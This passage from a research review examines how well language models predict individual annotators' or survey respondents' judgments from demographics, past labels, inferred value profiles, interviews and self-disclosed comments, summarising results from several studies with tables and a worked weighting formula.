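| One past label instead of many | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
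| No training on the competition dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Past labels mattered far more than demographics. Cutting the past labels to a single example made predictions significantly worse on all four datasets. Removing the demographic details made a significant difference only on irony, where it added about six errors per thousand labels. This agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add nothing once a model can identify the annotator, although the sarcasm data included only age and gender, so there was little demographic information to remove.

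Examples help only a little on irony, however. With one past label the system got 305 labels wrong per thousand, and with about 16 it got 289 wrong. Always choosing the most frequent label gets 316 wrong. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no label reveals less about a person than a rating on a scale. The prompts also had room for only 16 of each annotator's training labels, out of about 120, while for sarcasm they had room for nearly all of them.

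On the paraphrase task, the distance almost halved when the model received 35 examples instead of one. Some of that improvement could come from learning how people in this dataset use its unusual scale from −5 to 5, rather than about the individual annotator. The ablation doesn't include a control prompt filled with another annotator's labels. This ambiguity is less of a concern for irony and sarcasm, where training had already taught the model what typical labels look like.

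The paraphrase prompts also included the annotator's ID, which Sorensen and Choi left out of the other prompts by mistake. With one example, the model could in principle have used what it had learned about that ID in training, but its distance still rose from 0.119 to 0.216. They conclude that the model uses labels in the prompt much better than labels learned in training. I think this is too general, because the paraphrase data yields only about 80 training texts of 20 ratings each, which is little data for learning what four IDs stand for.

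Training on the competition data significantly improved the model's results on irony and sarcasm. Without either kind of training, the same model did worse on irony than always choosing the most frequent label. Gemma with 27 billion parameters and without extra training scored 0.312 on irony and 0.176 on sarcasm, still worse than the trained model with 12 billion. Neither kind of training made a significant difference on paraphrase and inference, but those test sets have only 50 items each.

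Long prompts are also slow to process. Predicting the 18,693 irony labels in the test set took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor, or about 4.5 seconds per label, though Sorensen and Choi didn't optimise the software for speed.

### When training works better than prompting

On the two datasets with four annotators, the best system was twinhter, a BERT-based model that treats each combination of text and annotator as a separate training example. Its average error on paraphrases was 0.8 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 1.2 for Opt-ICL, and its error rate on inference was less than half of Opt-ICL's. Twinhter could train on all of the several hundred labels from each annotator, while Opt-ICL's prompts held about 30. On datasets with hundreds of annotators and fewer labels from each, twinhter did no better than the baseline.

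The trained encoders also gained more from demographics than Opt-ICL did. The McMaster team found that nationality and ethnicity helped its model most, and the twinhter team found that annotator details helped more on the datasets with few annotators. But with only four annotators, all of them in the training data, a description like "26-year-old Chinese man, master's student" can identify a single annotator, so these gains are weak evidence that nationality predicts judgments. On irony, which had far more annotators, McMaster's system didn't significantly beat the baseline.

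*Personalized Large Language Models* (Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues, 2024) compared training and prompting more directly. It used GoEmotions, which has 28 possible labels, and Unhealthy Conversations, where annotators marked news comments for hostility, sarcasm and similar qualities. One method fine-tuned a model on inputs that included the annotator's ID. The other put one or two of the annotator's past labels in the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning. The scores below are macro-average F1, in percentage points.

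| Model and input | GoEmotions | Unhealthy Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompt with no examples | 22.2 | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt with two examples | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned without ID | 28.4 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with ID | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4, prompt with no examples | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4, prompt with two examples | 26.6 | 30.6 |

The two fine-tuned versions provide good evidence that an ID helps, at least for known annotators. As with Llama 3 8B in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, a model of this size could learn from an ID written in the text. The comparison with prompting is much less fair, because two examples can't show how somebody uses 28 emotion labels. After the researchers removed people with few labels, the average annotator had about 2,000 training labels in GoEmotions and 400 in Unhealthy Conversations. Opt-ICL also did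 much worse with one example than with many. Fine-tuning also teaches the task itself, which is why Mistral improved even without an ID.

The paper's largest gain from personalisation, about 164%, comes from StableLM, a model with 3 billion parameters. That figure is inflated because the version without IDs scored unusually poorly, at 16.9. When StableLM wrote out its labels as text instead of using a separate classification layer, it scored 29.6 without IDs and 48.5 with them, a gain of 64%.

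### Which past answers to show

If the whole label history doesn't fit in the prompt, somebody has to choose part of it. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared two ways of choosing ten examples. One favours items that resemble the new one. It picks them one at a time, each time taking the item with the highest value of

0.7 × similarity to the new item − 0.3 × similarity to the closest item already chosen

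where the second term stops the prompt from filling up with near-duplicates. The other method draws examples so that the labels appear in roughly the same proportions as in the annotator's history. If Dana gave a 4 to half her items, about half the examples will have a rating of 4.

Similar items worked slightly better than matched proportions for irony with all three models tested. GPT-4o's error rate was 0.294 with similar items and 0.300 with matched proportions. On the other datasets, neither method consistently predicted individual labels better. Matched proportions more often gave the better prediction of the spread of labels for each item, perhaps because they show the model which part of the scale the annotator uses.

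Ignatev and colleagues expected the second method to reveal the rules of thumb behind a person's labels, but they accept that the error rates don't support this. The models did pick up some obvious habits. One of the four paraphrase annotators used the label 0 far more often than the others, and the models reproduced this. They also never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it.

The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of examples. On irony, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had error rates between 0.375 and 0.399, well above the 0.316 from always choosing the most frequent label. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak support for some of the nine languages. All the models tended to predict that annotators would agree when a text looked straightforward. In one example, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are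 you?" More than half the annotators considered this ironic, perhaps because they took it as a joke about the writer's age, but nothing in the post makes the irony obvious.

For datasets that include annotators' written explanations, the researchers also added these to the examples. This lowered GPT-4o's error rate on inference by about two percentage points but raised Llama's by one to three.

Similarity seems to matter more when the past answers cover a range of subjects. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) tested this in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, using the Pew surveys in OpinionQA with 100 respondents for each of 15 topics. They used a fifth of each person's answers as evidence and had GPT-3 predict the rest. Each past answer became a sentence in the prompt, such as "I attend gun shows sometimes."

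| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and political ideology | 47% |
| 3 most relevant past answers | 51% |
| 8 most relevant past answers | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 past answers | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and 8 most relevant past answers | 54% |

Three relevant answers alone did as well as up to 16 answers combined with demographics and ideology. Past answers also helped more than the categories did. Adding eight answers to demographics and ideology raised accuracy by seven points, while adding demographics and ideology to the eight answers raised it by two. The categories still helped somewhat here, unlike in most of the annotation experiments, as we would expect with political questions.

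Adding eight of a respondent's past answers to their demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on questions about guns, but lowered it slightly, from 49% to 48%, on questions about automation. A misleading past answer can also override useful demographic information. GPT-3 correctly predicted from demographics and ideology alone that one respondent, a Black Democrat, supported the Black Lives Matter movement. It predicted the opposite when the prompt also included the respondent's answer that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well.

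Newer models can read far longer histories, but more text doesn't always help. In *MEMORYCD*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models years of a person's Amazon reviews and asked them to predict that person's star rating for another product. For books, GPT-5's average error was 0.33 stars when it read the history directly and 0.36 when a separate system stored the history and passed it selected information. The same system cut Claude Sonnet 4's error from 0.67 to 0.40. These results suggest that the best way to present a long history depends on the model. However, rating a product is a different task from annotating a text, and the errors are hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to simply guess the person's usual rating.

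### Five hundred answers from one person

If a model can form a general picture of somebody from past answers, hundreds of answers should let it predict what that person would say about almost anything. Studies of digital twins, or simulations of particular people, test this idea. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans spend nearly two and a half hours each answering about 500 questions on their demographics, personality, reasoning, finances and purchases. They gave GPT-4.1-mini most of a person's answers in its prompt and had it predict the rest, which came from 16 classic psychology experiments and a pricing study.

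The twins were 71.7% accurate, where accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale. When people answered the same questions again a few weeks later, they matched their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that twins reach 88% of human consistency. But random guessing is 59.2% accurate, so the twins' gain over guessing was only 56% of the gain from people's own repeated answers. Accuracy stayed between about 68% and 72% in the dozen variations the researchers tried, including other models, a written summary in place of the answers, and fine-tuning on 500 examples.

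A model's general tendencies can also override the person's answers. In one question, people could take a vaccine against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, but the vaccine had a 5% chance of killing them. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of their twins.

The study had no demographics-only version, so it couldn't show whether the several hundred other answers were useful. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) added this comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

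| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's predictions were no more accurate with a person's full set of answers than with the 14 demographic details, to within statistical error. Accuracy isn't very sensitive to individual differences, because a model can score well by always predicting something near the average. The correlation is more informative, since it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also have twins who gave higher answers. It did improve with the extra answers, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance. Some of that may not reflect individual differences, since the model had a correlation of 0.08 even without personal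 information. This may be because different experimental groups saw different versions of a question, and each twin was given the same version as its person.

Peng and colleagues list insufficient individuation and stereotyping among the ways twins distort human behaviour. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did, as happens with demographic personas.

Other twins have done better. Toubia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and others that built twins from interviews with more than 1,000 people. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), those twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 83% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers, compared with 74% for twins given only demographics. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data isn't public, so nobody else can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.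 Park's study also reports much higher correlations than Peng's, but it calculates them across one person's answers to many questions. A model can do well on that measure by predicting high numbers for the questions that most people answer with high numbers.

The twin results are compatible with those from LeWiDi-2025, because the prompts contained very different kinds of past answers. Opt-ICL predicted a person's sarcasm rating from about 29 of their other sarcasm ratings, on the same scale and for the same kind of conversation. The twins' prompts contained answers to personality tests and arithmetic problems, and the new questions were about hiring algorithms or luxury goods. Hwang and colleagues' survey questions fall between the two, since the past answers came from the same poll as the question being predicted. The mega-study's twins also weren't trained to use the past answers. Opt-ICL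 was trained on the competition data, and without that training it lost about 40% of its advantage over the baseline on sarcasm.

Past labels probably help predict similar labels, but their value probably falls quickly as the new question becomes less related to them. *Synthetic Personalities* proposes building twins from existing survey panels, which ask the same people hundreds of questions on many topics over time. Researchers could use such data to test this directly by holding the number of past answers constant, varying how closely they relate to the new question, and comparing each version with a demographics-only prompt.

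## Do free-text descriptions of a person work better than demographic categories?

Free text about an annotator can contain far more than their age, gender, race and level of education, and a language model can read it without special preparation. Some of it comes from annotators themselves, who write a paragraph about their lives, answer an interviewer's questions or mention personal details in online comments. They may mention a divorce or a hospital job but leave out what matters for the task. A language model can also infer a description, called a value profile, from an annotator's past labels. This profile is always relevant to the task, but it can't be made for someone who has no past labels.

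In large experiments, value profiles and long interviews have both predicted people's judgments better than demographic categories, though not on every task. A short paragraph of self-description has done no better than the categories.

### From labels to a profile and back

Sorensen and colleagues built a system from two language models. The encoder reads a person's past labels and writes the value profile. The decoder reads the profile and a new item and gives a probability for each possible label. The researchers told the encoder to list values or beliefs the person may have, and let it speculate, but asked for general beliefs instead of comments on particular items. They trained the decoder on half of the annotators and tested it on the other half. For each test annotator, the encoder wrote a profile from some of the person's labels, and the decoder predicted the rest.

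Dana, who objects to swearing more than to stereotypes, might get a profile such as "Dana dislikes profanity but tolerates sweeping statements about groups if the tone is calm."

Only the decoder, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, was trained. The encoder was prompted but not trained, partly to keep the profiles readable. Training both models together could have lowered the loss by turning the profiles into a code that looked like English but meant something else.

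For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the decoder on the same people and labels, giving each copy either no information about the annotator, a list of demographic details, or the past labels as in-context examples.

### Usable information, with invented numbers

The researchers compared these inputs by their usable information, the drop in the decoder's loss when it receives something about the annotator.

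Suppose Dana labels two new comments. She marks the one full of swearing as offensive and the one that states a stereotype as inoffensive. The table shows the probability each decoder assigned to the label she chose. The losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Information about Dana | Swearing | Stereotype | Average loss | Usable information |
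|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.602 | 0 |
| Demographics | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.562 | 0.040 |
| Value profile | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.290 | 0.312 |
| Past labels | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.231 | 0.371 |

The profile preserves 0.312 / 0.371, or 84%, of the usable information in the labels that the encoder read.

The measure counts only information that is usable by the decoder, so a description that a psychologist could learn a great deal from scores zero if the decoder can't use it. The score can also be negative. If Dana's profile wrongly described her as relaxed about swearing, the decoder would predict her judgments less accurately than with no profile.

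### Results on six datasets

Three of the six datasets are familiar: OpinionQA, Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and DICES-990. ValuePrism contains moral judgments, Habermas contains opinions that people in the UK gave on a seven-point scale, and Prism records which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The table gives usable information in nats, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest of three encoders. The column for past labels uses up to 8, 16 or 32 labels, depending on the dataset.

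| Dataset | Demographics | Value profile | Past labels | Profile and demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Toxicity | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.059 |
| DICES-990 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| ValuePrism | none recorded | 0.286 | 0.305 | none recorded |
| Habermas | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| Prism | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Habermas and Prism have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, so their figures are unreliable. Past labels helped most in all four larger datasets. Profiles beat demographics on toxicity and on chatbot safety, where demographics helped very little. On toxicity, the decoder was 70.5% accurate with no information about the annotator, 70.7% with demographics, 74.8% with a profile and 76.3% with past labels.

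OpinionQA is the exception. Demographics beat profiles there, largely because the categories include political ideology and party. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while sex, education and race each provided between 0.002 and 0.004.

Adding demographics to the profile raised the usable information on OpinionQA from 0.117 to 0.158 nats, as much as 32 past answers provided. It also helped on Habermas, another set of political questions, but not on toxicity or chatbot safety. Sorensen and colleagues describe the combination as generally the best representation, which is accurate for opinion surveys but not for labelling offensive or unsafe text.

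The main finding is that profiles preserve more than 70% of the usable information in past labels. This holds on the four larger datasets, with 74% on OpinionQA, 76% on toxicity, 71% on DICES-990 and 94% on ValuePrism. But each ValuePrism "annotator" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, and its labels record how that value bears on various actions, so a short text about values should describe it almost perfectly.

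The result also depends on a strong encoder. Profiles written by the two versions of Gemma 2 preserved only 18% and 33% of the information on toxicity. On DICES-990, the decoder predicted worse with these profiles than with no information.

On OpinionQA, the decoder predicted a person's answers exactly as well from a profile as from eight past answers. On the toxicity and DICES-990 datasets, a profile did better than four past labels and worse than eight. Even the full set of past labels reduced the decoder's loss by only 14% to 16% on these three datasets, so most of the uncertainty about a person's next answer remained whichever description the decoder received.

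### What a readable profile offers in return

A profile of a few phrases can't preserve everything in a list of labels, and it also omits habits of expression. Sorensen and colleagues had a decoder predict the written reasons that Habermas participants gave for their opinions. Past examples improved its predictions, but profiles didn't. Some participants began every answer with the same phrase, a habit that appears in their past answers but not in a list of their values.

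But an annotator can read and dispute a free-text description. Dana can't interpret a vector of 768 numbers, and she might not see what a model would infer from thirty of her own labels. She can see at once that the line "Tolerates sweeping statements about groups" is wrong, or that it is right but she would rather not have it on file. She could then delete or rewrite it.

This only works if the decoder responds to the plain meaning of the words. To check, the researchers took an item and two profiles that led to very different predictions, then asked Gemini which prediction belonged to which profile. In one example, the question was about choosing not to get a vaccine, and the profiles described someone who puts the collective good first and someone who believes strongly in individual liberty. Gemini matched the predictions correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset (guessing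 would get 50%). The test used the pairs with the largest differences, which are the easiest to match, and Gemini did the matching instead of people. Still, the results are good evidence that editing a profile would change the predictions in the direction a reader expects.

Sorensen and colleagues propose letting people edit their profiles, but they didn't test whether this makes the predictions more accurate. They also leave asking people how well their profiles represent them to future work. In ValuePrism, each annotator is a named value, so the researchers could give the decoder the true description. This provided 0.358 nats of information, more than 32 past labels did, which suggests that people's corrections could help, at least for an annotator who consistently applies one value.

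People are less consistent, and different values could lead to the same labels. Someone who rates swearing as offensive may dislike vulgarity, worry about children reading it or associate it with threats. The encoder has to infer the reason from the labels, and a wrong inference may cause no errors until the decoder predicts a label for an item where the reason matters.

### Grouping people by profile

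Researchers can also use the profiles to group annotators without demographics. Sorensen and colleagues randomly chose 100 profiles as candidates and measured how well the decoder predicted each annotator's past labels when it used each candidate as that person's profile. They then searched for the two, four or eight candidates that gave the lowest total loss when each annotator was assigned the best-fitting one. They assigned new annotators in the same way, using their past labels. Unlike methods that compare people's labels on the same texts, this one works even if no two people have labelled the same item.

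The table gives usable information in nats and compares these groups with the most predictive demographic category in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best single category | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups | Own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.091, ideology | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| Toxicity | 0.010, importance of religion | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| DICES-990 | 0.002, country | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 | 0.074 |

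Four groups based on profiles beat the best demographic category on all three datasets. The comparison slightly favors the profile groups, because assigning someone to one requires some of their labels, while assigning them to a demographic category requires only a form. On OpinionQA, the groups largely matched political views, with nearly all of one group describing themselves as conservative and most of the other as liberal. On DICES-990, the groups didn't correspond to any demographic category. One of the two groups had a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other reacted strongly to open negativity.

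In DICES-990, eight shared profiles predicted people's labels better than profiles written for each person. The encoder writes each individual profile once, with no check against the labels, whereas the grouping procedure keeps whichever text predicts them best. This suggests that individual profiles could be improved simply by writing several for each person and keeping the one that best predicts their labels.

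On toxicity, eight groups captured less than half of the gain from past labels, and two groups captured none of it. Either the search missed the right groups, or people differ about toxicity in too many ways for a few types to describe.

### Two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of predicting people's answers from their own words. The researchers recruited 1,052 adults in the United States to talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script written by sociologists about childhood, work, family and views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The researchers then put each participant's entire transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

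The participants also answered survey questions, mainly from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, and played five games with real money, such as one where they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. They repeated all of this two weeks later. For comparison, some simulations received only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and others received a brief paragraph the person had written about their background, personality and demographic details.

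The first version of the paper reported a normalised accuracy of 85% for the interview-based simulations. Normalised accuracy is the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which the participant gave the same answers when asked again.

On average, the simulations chose the right answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. Normalised accuracy was 71% for simulations based on demographics and 70% for those based on the self-written paragraph.

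As with the digital twins, this division makes every score look higher, including the scores of methods that use no information about the individual. A retitled 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, shows this. It repeats the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions. It also adds simulations given the person's other survey answers. The right-hand column divides each figure by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers.

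| Method | Correct answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A rule that gives everyone the same answer has a normalised accuracy of 75%. Predictions based on the interview closed half of the gap between that rule and the participants' own consistency, while predictions based on demographics closed about a twentieth. The rule has an advantage because it uses the sample's real answers, which the language model never saw. Even so, the difference between the interview and the demographic description is too large to dismiss.

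The self-written paragraph failed, probably because the model had only a few sentences about the person's background and relied on what it associates with such people. Park and colleagues compared each simulation's answers with the real person's and with those of a simulation built from that person's demographics. Simulations based on the paragraph matched the demographic simulation more often than the real person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers matched the real person slightly more often, by 3.6 points.

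The benefit of the interview doesn't depend on the full two hours. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A random fifth of a long interview still touches on many subjects, though, so a real 24-minute interview might do worse. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so most of the useful material was in the facts rather than the way people spoke. In the revision, a language model classified about one survey question in ten as answered directly in the transcript and about four in ten as inferable from it. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

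Some of the original claims have not held up in the revision:

- The first version concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys, because simulations built from survey and game data had a normalised accuracy of only 76%. In the revision the two kinds of material did equally well. The language model had changed, but so had the rules. The first version hid every answer from the same category as the question, while the revision hid only the questions being asked, so its survey simulations could draw on closely related answers.
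- The first version reported that interviews made accuracy more equal across racial and ideological groups. In the revision, the interview didn't significantly narrow the gap between ideological groups, and it widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 percentage points.
- The interviews never made predictions about the money games significantly more accurate. In the revision, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave 0.28.

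*Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that matching recorded answers is a narrow kind of resemblance, because nobody who knew the participants tried to tell them apart from their simulations. Five of the researchers have financial interests in companies that simulate people with AI, although the study's design and data collection predate those companies.

The main limitation for predicting annotators is that Park and colleagues' simulations answered survey questions rather than labelling texts. An interview about someone's childhood and career might reveal little about whether they mind swearing. They warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting if the task concerned exercise. Their simulations did best with interviews when the questions were about work, religion and well-being, but did best with survey answers when the questions were about attitudes, which are more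 like annotators' judgments.

### Personal details in Reddit comments

People also describe themselves without being asked. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with a verdict on whether the writer was at fault. The researchers treated these users as annotators and tried to predict their verdicts from their other comments on the forum. The data contains 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 people, who had written another 3.6 million comments.

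The researchers used search patterns to find comments containing four types of personal statement: demographics ("I'm 22 yrs old"), attitudes ("I think it's ridiculous that…"), experiences (including hobbies, possessions and work) and relationships. For each verdict, they selected up to five of the person's comments that were most similar to the new post and converted them into vectors with a small text encoder. A classifier then predicted the verdict. About 70% of verdicts found no fault.

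| Comments from the annotator | Accuracy | Macro-average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| With relationship statements | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| With statements of experience | 66.7 | 56.1 |
| With statements of attitude | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| With demographic statements | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Five at random | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the new post | 71.4 | 62.6 |

Henderson and colleagues conclude that demographic statements are the most useful of the four types, followed by attitudes. This seems to contradict the other evidence that attitudes predict judgments better than demographics do, but the result is weaker than it may appear. Demographic statements gave the highest F1, but relationship statements gave slightly higher accuracy. Accuracy is of little help here, because a model that always found no fault would be right about 70% of the time, more often than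 a model using any of the four types. Five randomly chosen comments, with or without personal details, gave an F1 only half a point lower than demographic comments did.

The four types of comment also differed in quality and quantity. When the researchers read 100 comments of each type, 9 of the demographic ones contained no clean personal statement, compared with 17 for attitudes and 25 for experiences. The attitude pattern matched phrases like "I think thats a good plan", from which a reader can't learn anything about the person without the rest of the conversation. About 69% of users had at least five demographic comments, while 48% had at least five about experiences.

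The study uses "demographic" more broadly than usual, to include anything that matched a general pattern for statements of identity, such as being an omnivore or "happily married and attractive". These general statements were more common than ages or genders among the comments the system selected. The study therefore shows that comments in which people say what they are can be somewhat useful, but it doesn't show that age and gender are.

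The clearest result, in the last row of the table, is that five comments on a similar subject raised F1 by 6.6 points over no comments. About three quarters of such comments contained none of the four types of statement. The comments came from a forum for judging behaviour, so many probably gave the person's opinion of a similar conflict. If so, they were more like past labels written in prose than self-descriptions. The researchers held out posts rather than people, so the comments may also have helped the model recognise users whose verdicts it had trained on.

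### Asking about attitudes directly

A questionnaire is much cheaper than an interview, and it avoids the noise of search patterns because everyone answers the same questions. Henderson and colleagues cite work by Sap and others in which how toxic people found a text was related to their political attitudes and attitudes to language, as well as their gender and race. Jaggi and colleagues' prompted models also predicted toxicity ratings better with survey answers than with demographics.

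Sorensen and colleagues found much less benefit on the same toxicity ratings. Their 18 items about each annotator included whether the person considers toxic comments a problem, whether they had been a target of them, and how important religion is to them. The items the researchers classed as being about values together provided 0.005 nats, compared with 0.060 for a value profile. The question about whether toxic comments are a problem, which sounds the most relevant, provided 0.001 nats.

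Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. The decoder was trained on only about 430 people, which makes a modest relation between an attitude and a label hard to learn, and reducing the five-point ratings to two labels discarded information about how strongly people reacted. The questions are also broad. Ruth and Dana could both agree that toxic comments are a problem and still disagree about which comments are toxic. Questions about swearing and stereotypes would distinguish them, but none of these experiments tested questions that specific.

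Prism allows one direct comparison between self-descriptions and inferred profiles. Participants' self-descriptions provided 0.006 nats, while the profiles Gemini inferred from a handful of their past choices provided 0.020. With so few ratings per person, the difference could easily be noise.

### Descriptions that don't match the person's preferences

An accurate description of a person can be useless if it concerns the wrong subject. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) test this problem in *VIBE-BENCH*, which covers chatbots that adapt to their users. In one task, a user talks about work and leisure, and later asks for help with a distressing event. The model has to infer the user's personality from the earlier conversations, then work out which way of handling emotions suits that personality. Searching the history for similar text doesn't help, because a conversation about sport doesn't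 resemble advice on coping with distress. Jiang and colleagues report that current methods for adapting models to a user rely largely on such surface similarity and don't reliably learn the deeper connection between the earlier conversations and the later request.

The users in that study are invented, though, and the "right" advice for each comes from published links between personality and coping strategies. The study therefore shows that models struggle to reason from one kind of fact to another, but it can't measure how often a real person's description fails to match what they want.

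Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model listed stable facts about each user, and hired readers judged whether the conversations supported them. The readers found problems with an additional 22% of these facts when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Among the facts they were unsure about, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one request for a translation that the user was learning French. Another 16% mistook details of the task for facts about the user. For example, one user asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant, and the model recorded that the user had five years of experience in marketing.

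Models also classified 20% to 40% more of these facts as relevant to a new request than people did. When a model used the relevant facts to adapt its reply, human judges rated the result no better than a generic reply in 54.6% of cases, although model judges gave the adapted replies inflated scores. These results concern chatbot replies, not predicted labels, but an encoder that writes value profiles could likewise infer a lasting trait from thin evidence, especially since its instructions allow speculation.

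Some of these errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the readers' judgments to flag unsupported facts, then sent the flagged facts back to the language model to revise. In a small test with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. A similar check could compare each line of a value profile with the labels it was based on before the profile is given to the decoder or shown to the annotator.

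## What can be predicted for someone who has given few labels or none?

Value profiles and annotator embeddings both depend on past labels, so Deng and colleagues' embeddings did not improve predictions for new annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains a separate small add-on to a language model for each annotator, calls this the cold-start problem.

A model can predict a new person's labels from the text alone or use the person's answers on a form, or researchers can ask the person to label a few items first.

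Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic categories made no noticeable difference to predictions for new annotators. Questions about attitudes and experiences may help more. When Jaggi and colleagues gave Mistral an annotator's demographics and survey answers but no past ratings, its average error fell from 0.78 to 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 it reached with past ratings alone. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Neither model had been trained on these annotators, so these answers should help about as much with a new person. But Sorensen and colleagues found little usable information in survey answers from the same dataset, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

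### Weighing the group's average against the person's own labels

Suppose Dana is new, and the researchers only want to estimate how strict she is in general. They know the average rating in her demographic group and the average of the n labels she has given so far. People in the group differ from its average with variance t. Each of Dana's labels differs from her own long-run average with variance s, so the average of n labels has an error variance of s/n. A simple estimate mixes the two averages:

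estimate = w × her own average + (1 − w) × group average

If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error is

w² × s/n + (1 − w)² × t

This is smallest when w × s/n = (1 − w) × t, which gives

w = nt / (nt + s)

The table uses t = 0.5 and s = 1. In the last column, the researchers don't know Dana's group, so they start from the average of all annotators. That column assumes the groups' averages have a variance of 0.05, which means group membership explains about 3% of the variance in labels. This is close to what Hu and Collier found for offensive Reddit comments.

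| Labels from Dana | Weight on her own average | Squared error, group known | Squared error, group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.046 |

Knowing Dana's group reduces the squared error by 0.05 when she has labelled nothing, by 0.012 after two labels and by about 0.001 after ten. Even if the groups differed far more, with a variance of 1 between them, the reduction would shrink quickly, from 1 with no labels to 0.125 after two and 0.01 after ten.

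Demographics should therefore matter most for people who have given no labels, on tasks where groups differ a lot. They remain useful after more labels when labels are noisy or when people within a group are alike. The two averages get equal weight after s/t labels, which is two here but would be ten if t were 0.1. This assumes the researchers know the group's average accurately, which they won't if only three people in the data share Dana's categories.

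The formula also ignores what the items are about. Suppose the group average is 3, and Ruth and Dana have rated only comments 1 and 2, which contain swearing. Dana's average is 4, so her estimate is 3.5. Ruth's average is 1.5, so hers is 2.25. Dana then rates both comments containing stereotypes 2, while Ruth rates them 4 and 5. The group average would have been closer to all four ratings.

A model could keep a separate average of the person's labels for each kind of content, but each average would use fewer labels. Ten labels spread over five kinds of content leave two for each, so the weight on the person's own labels falls from 0.83 to 0.5. This may be why, in Hwang and colleagues' survey experiment, adding demographics and political ideology to eight relevant past answers still improved predictions by two percentage points. The answers covered different questions, so they were less informative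 than eight repeated measurements of one opinion.

### Describing a new person by a few labels

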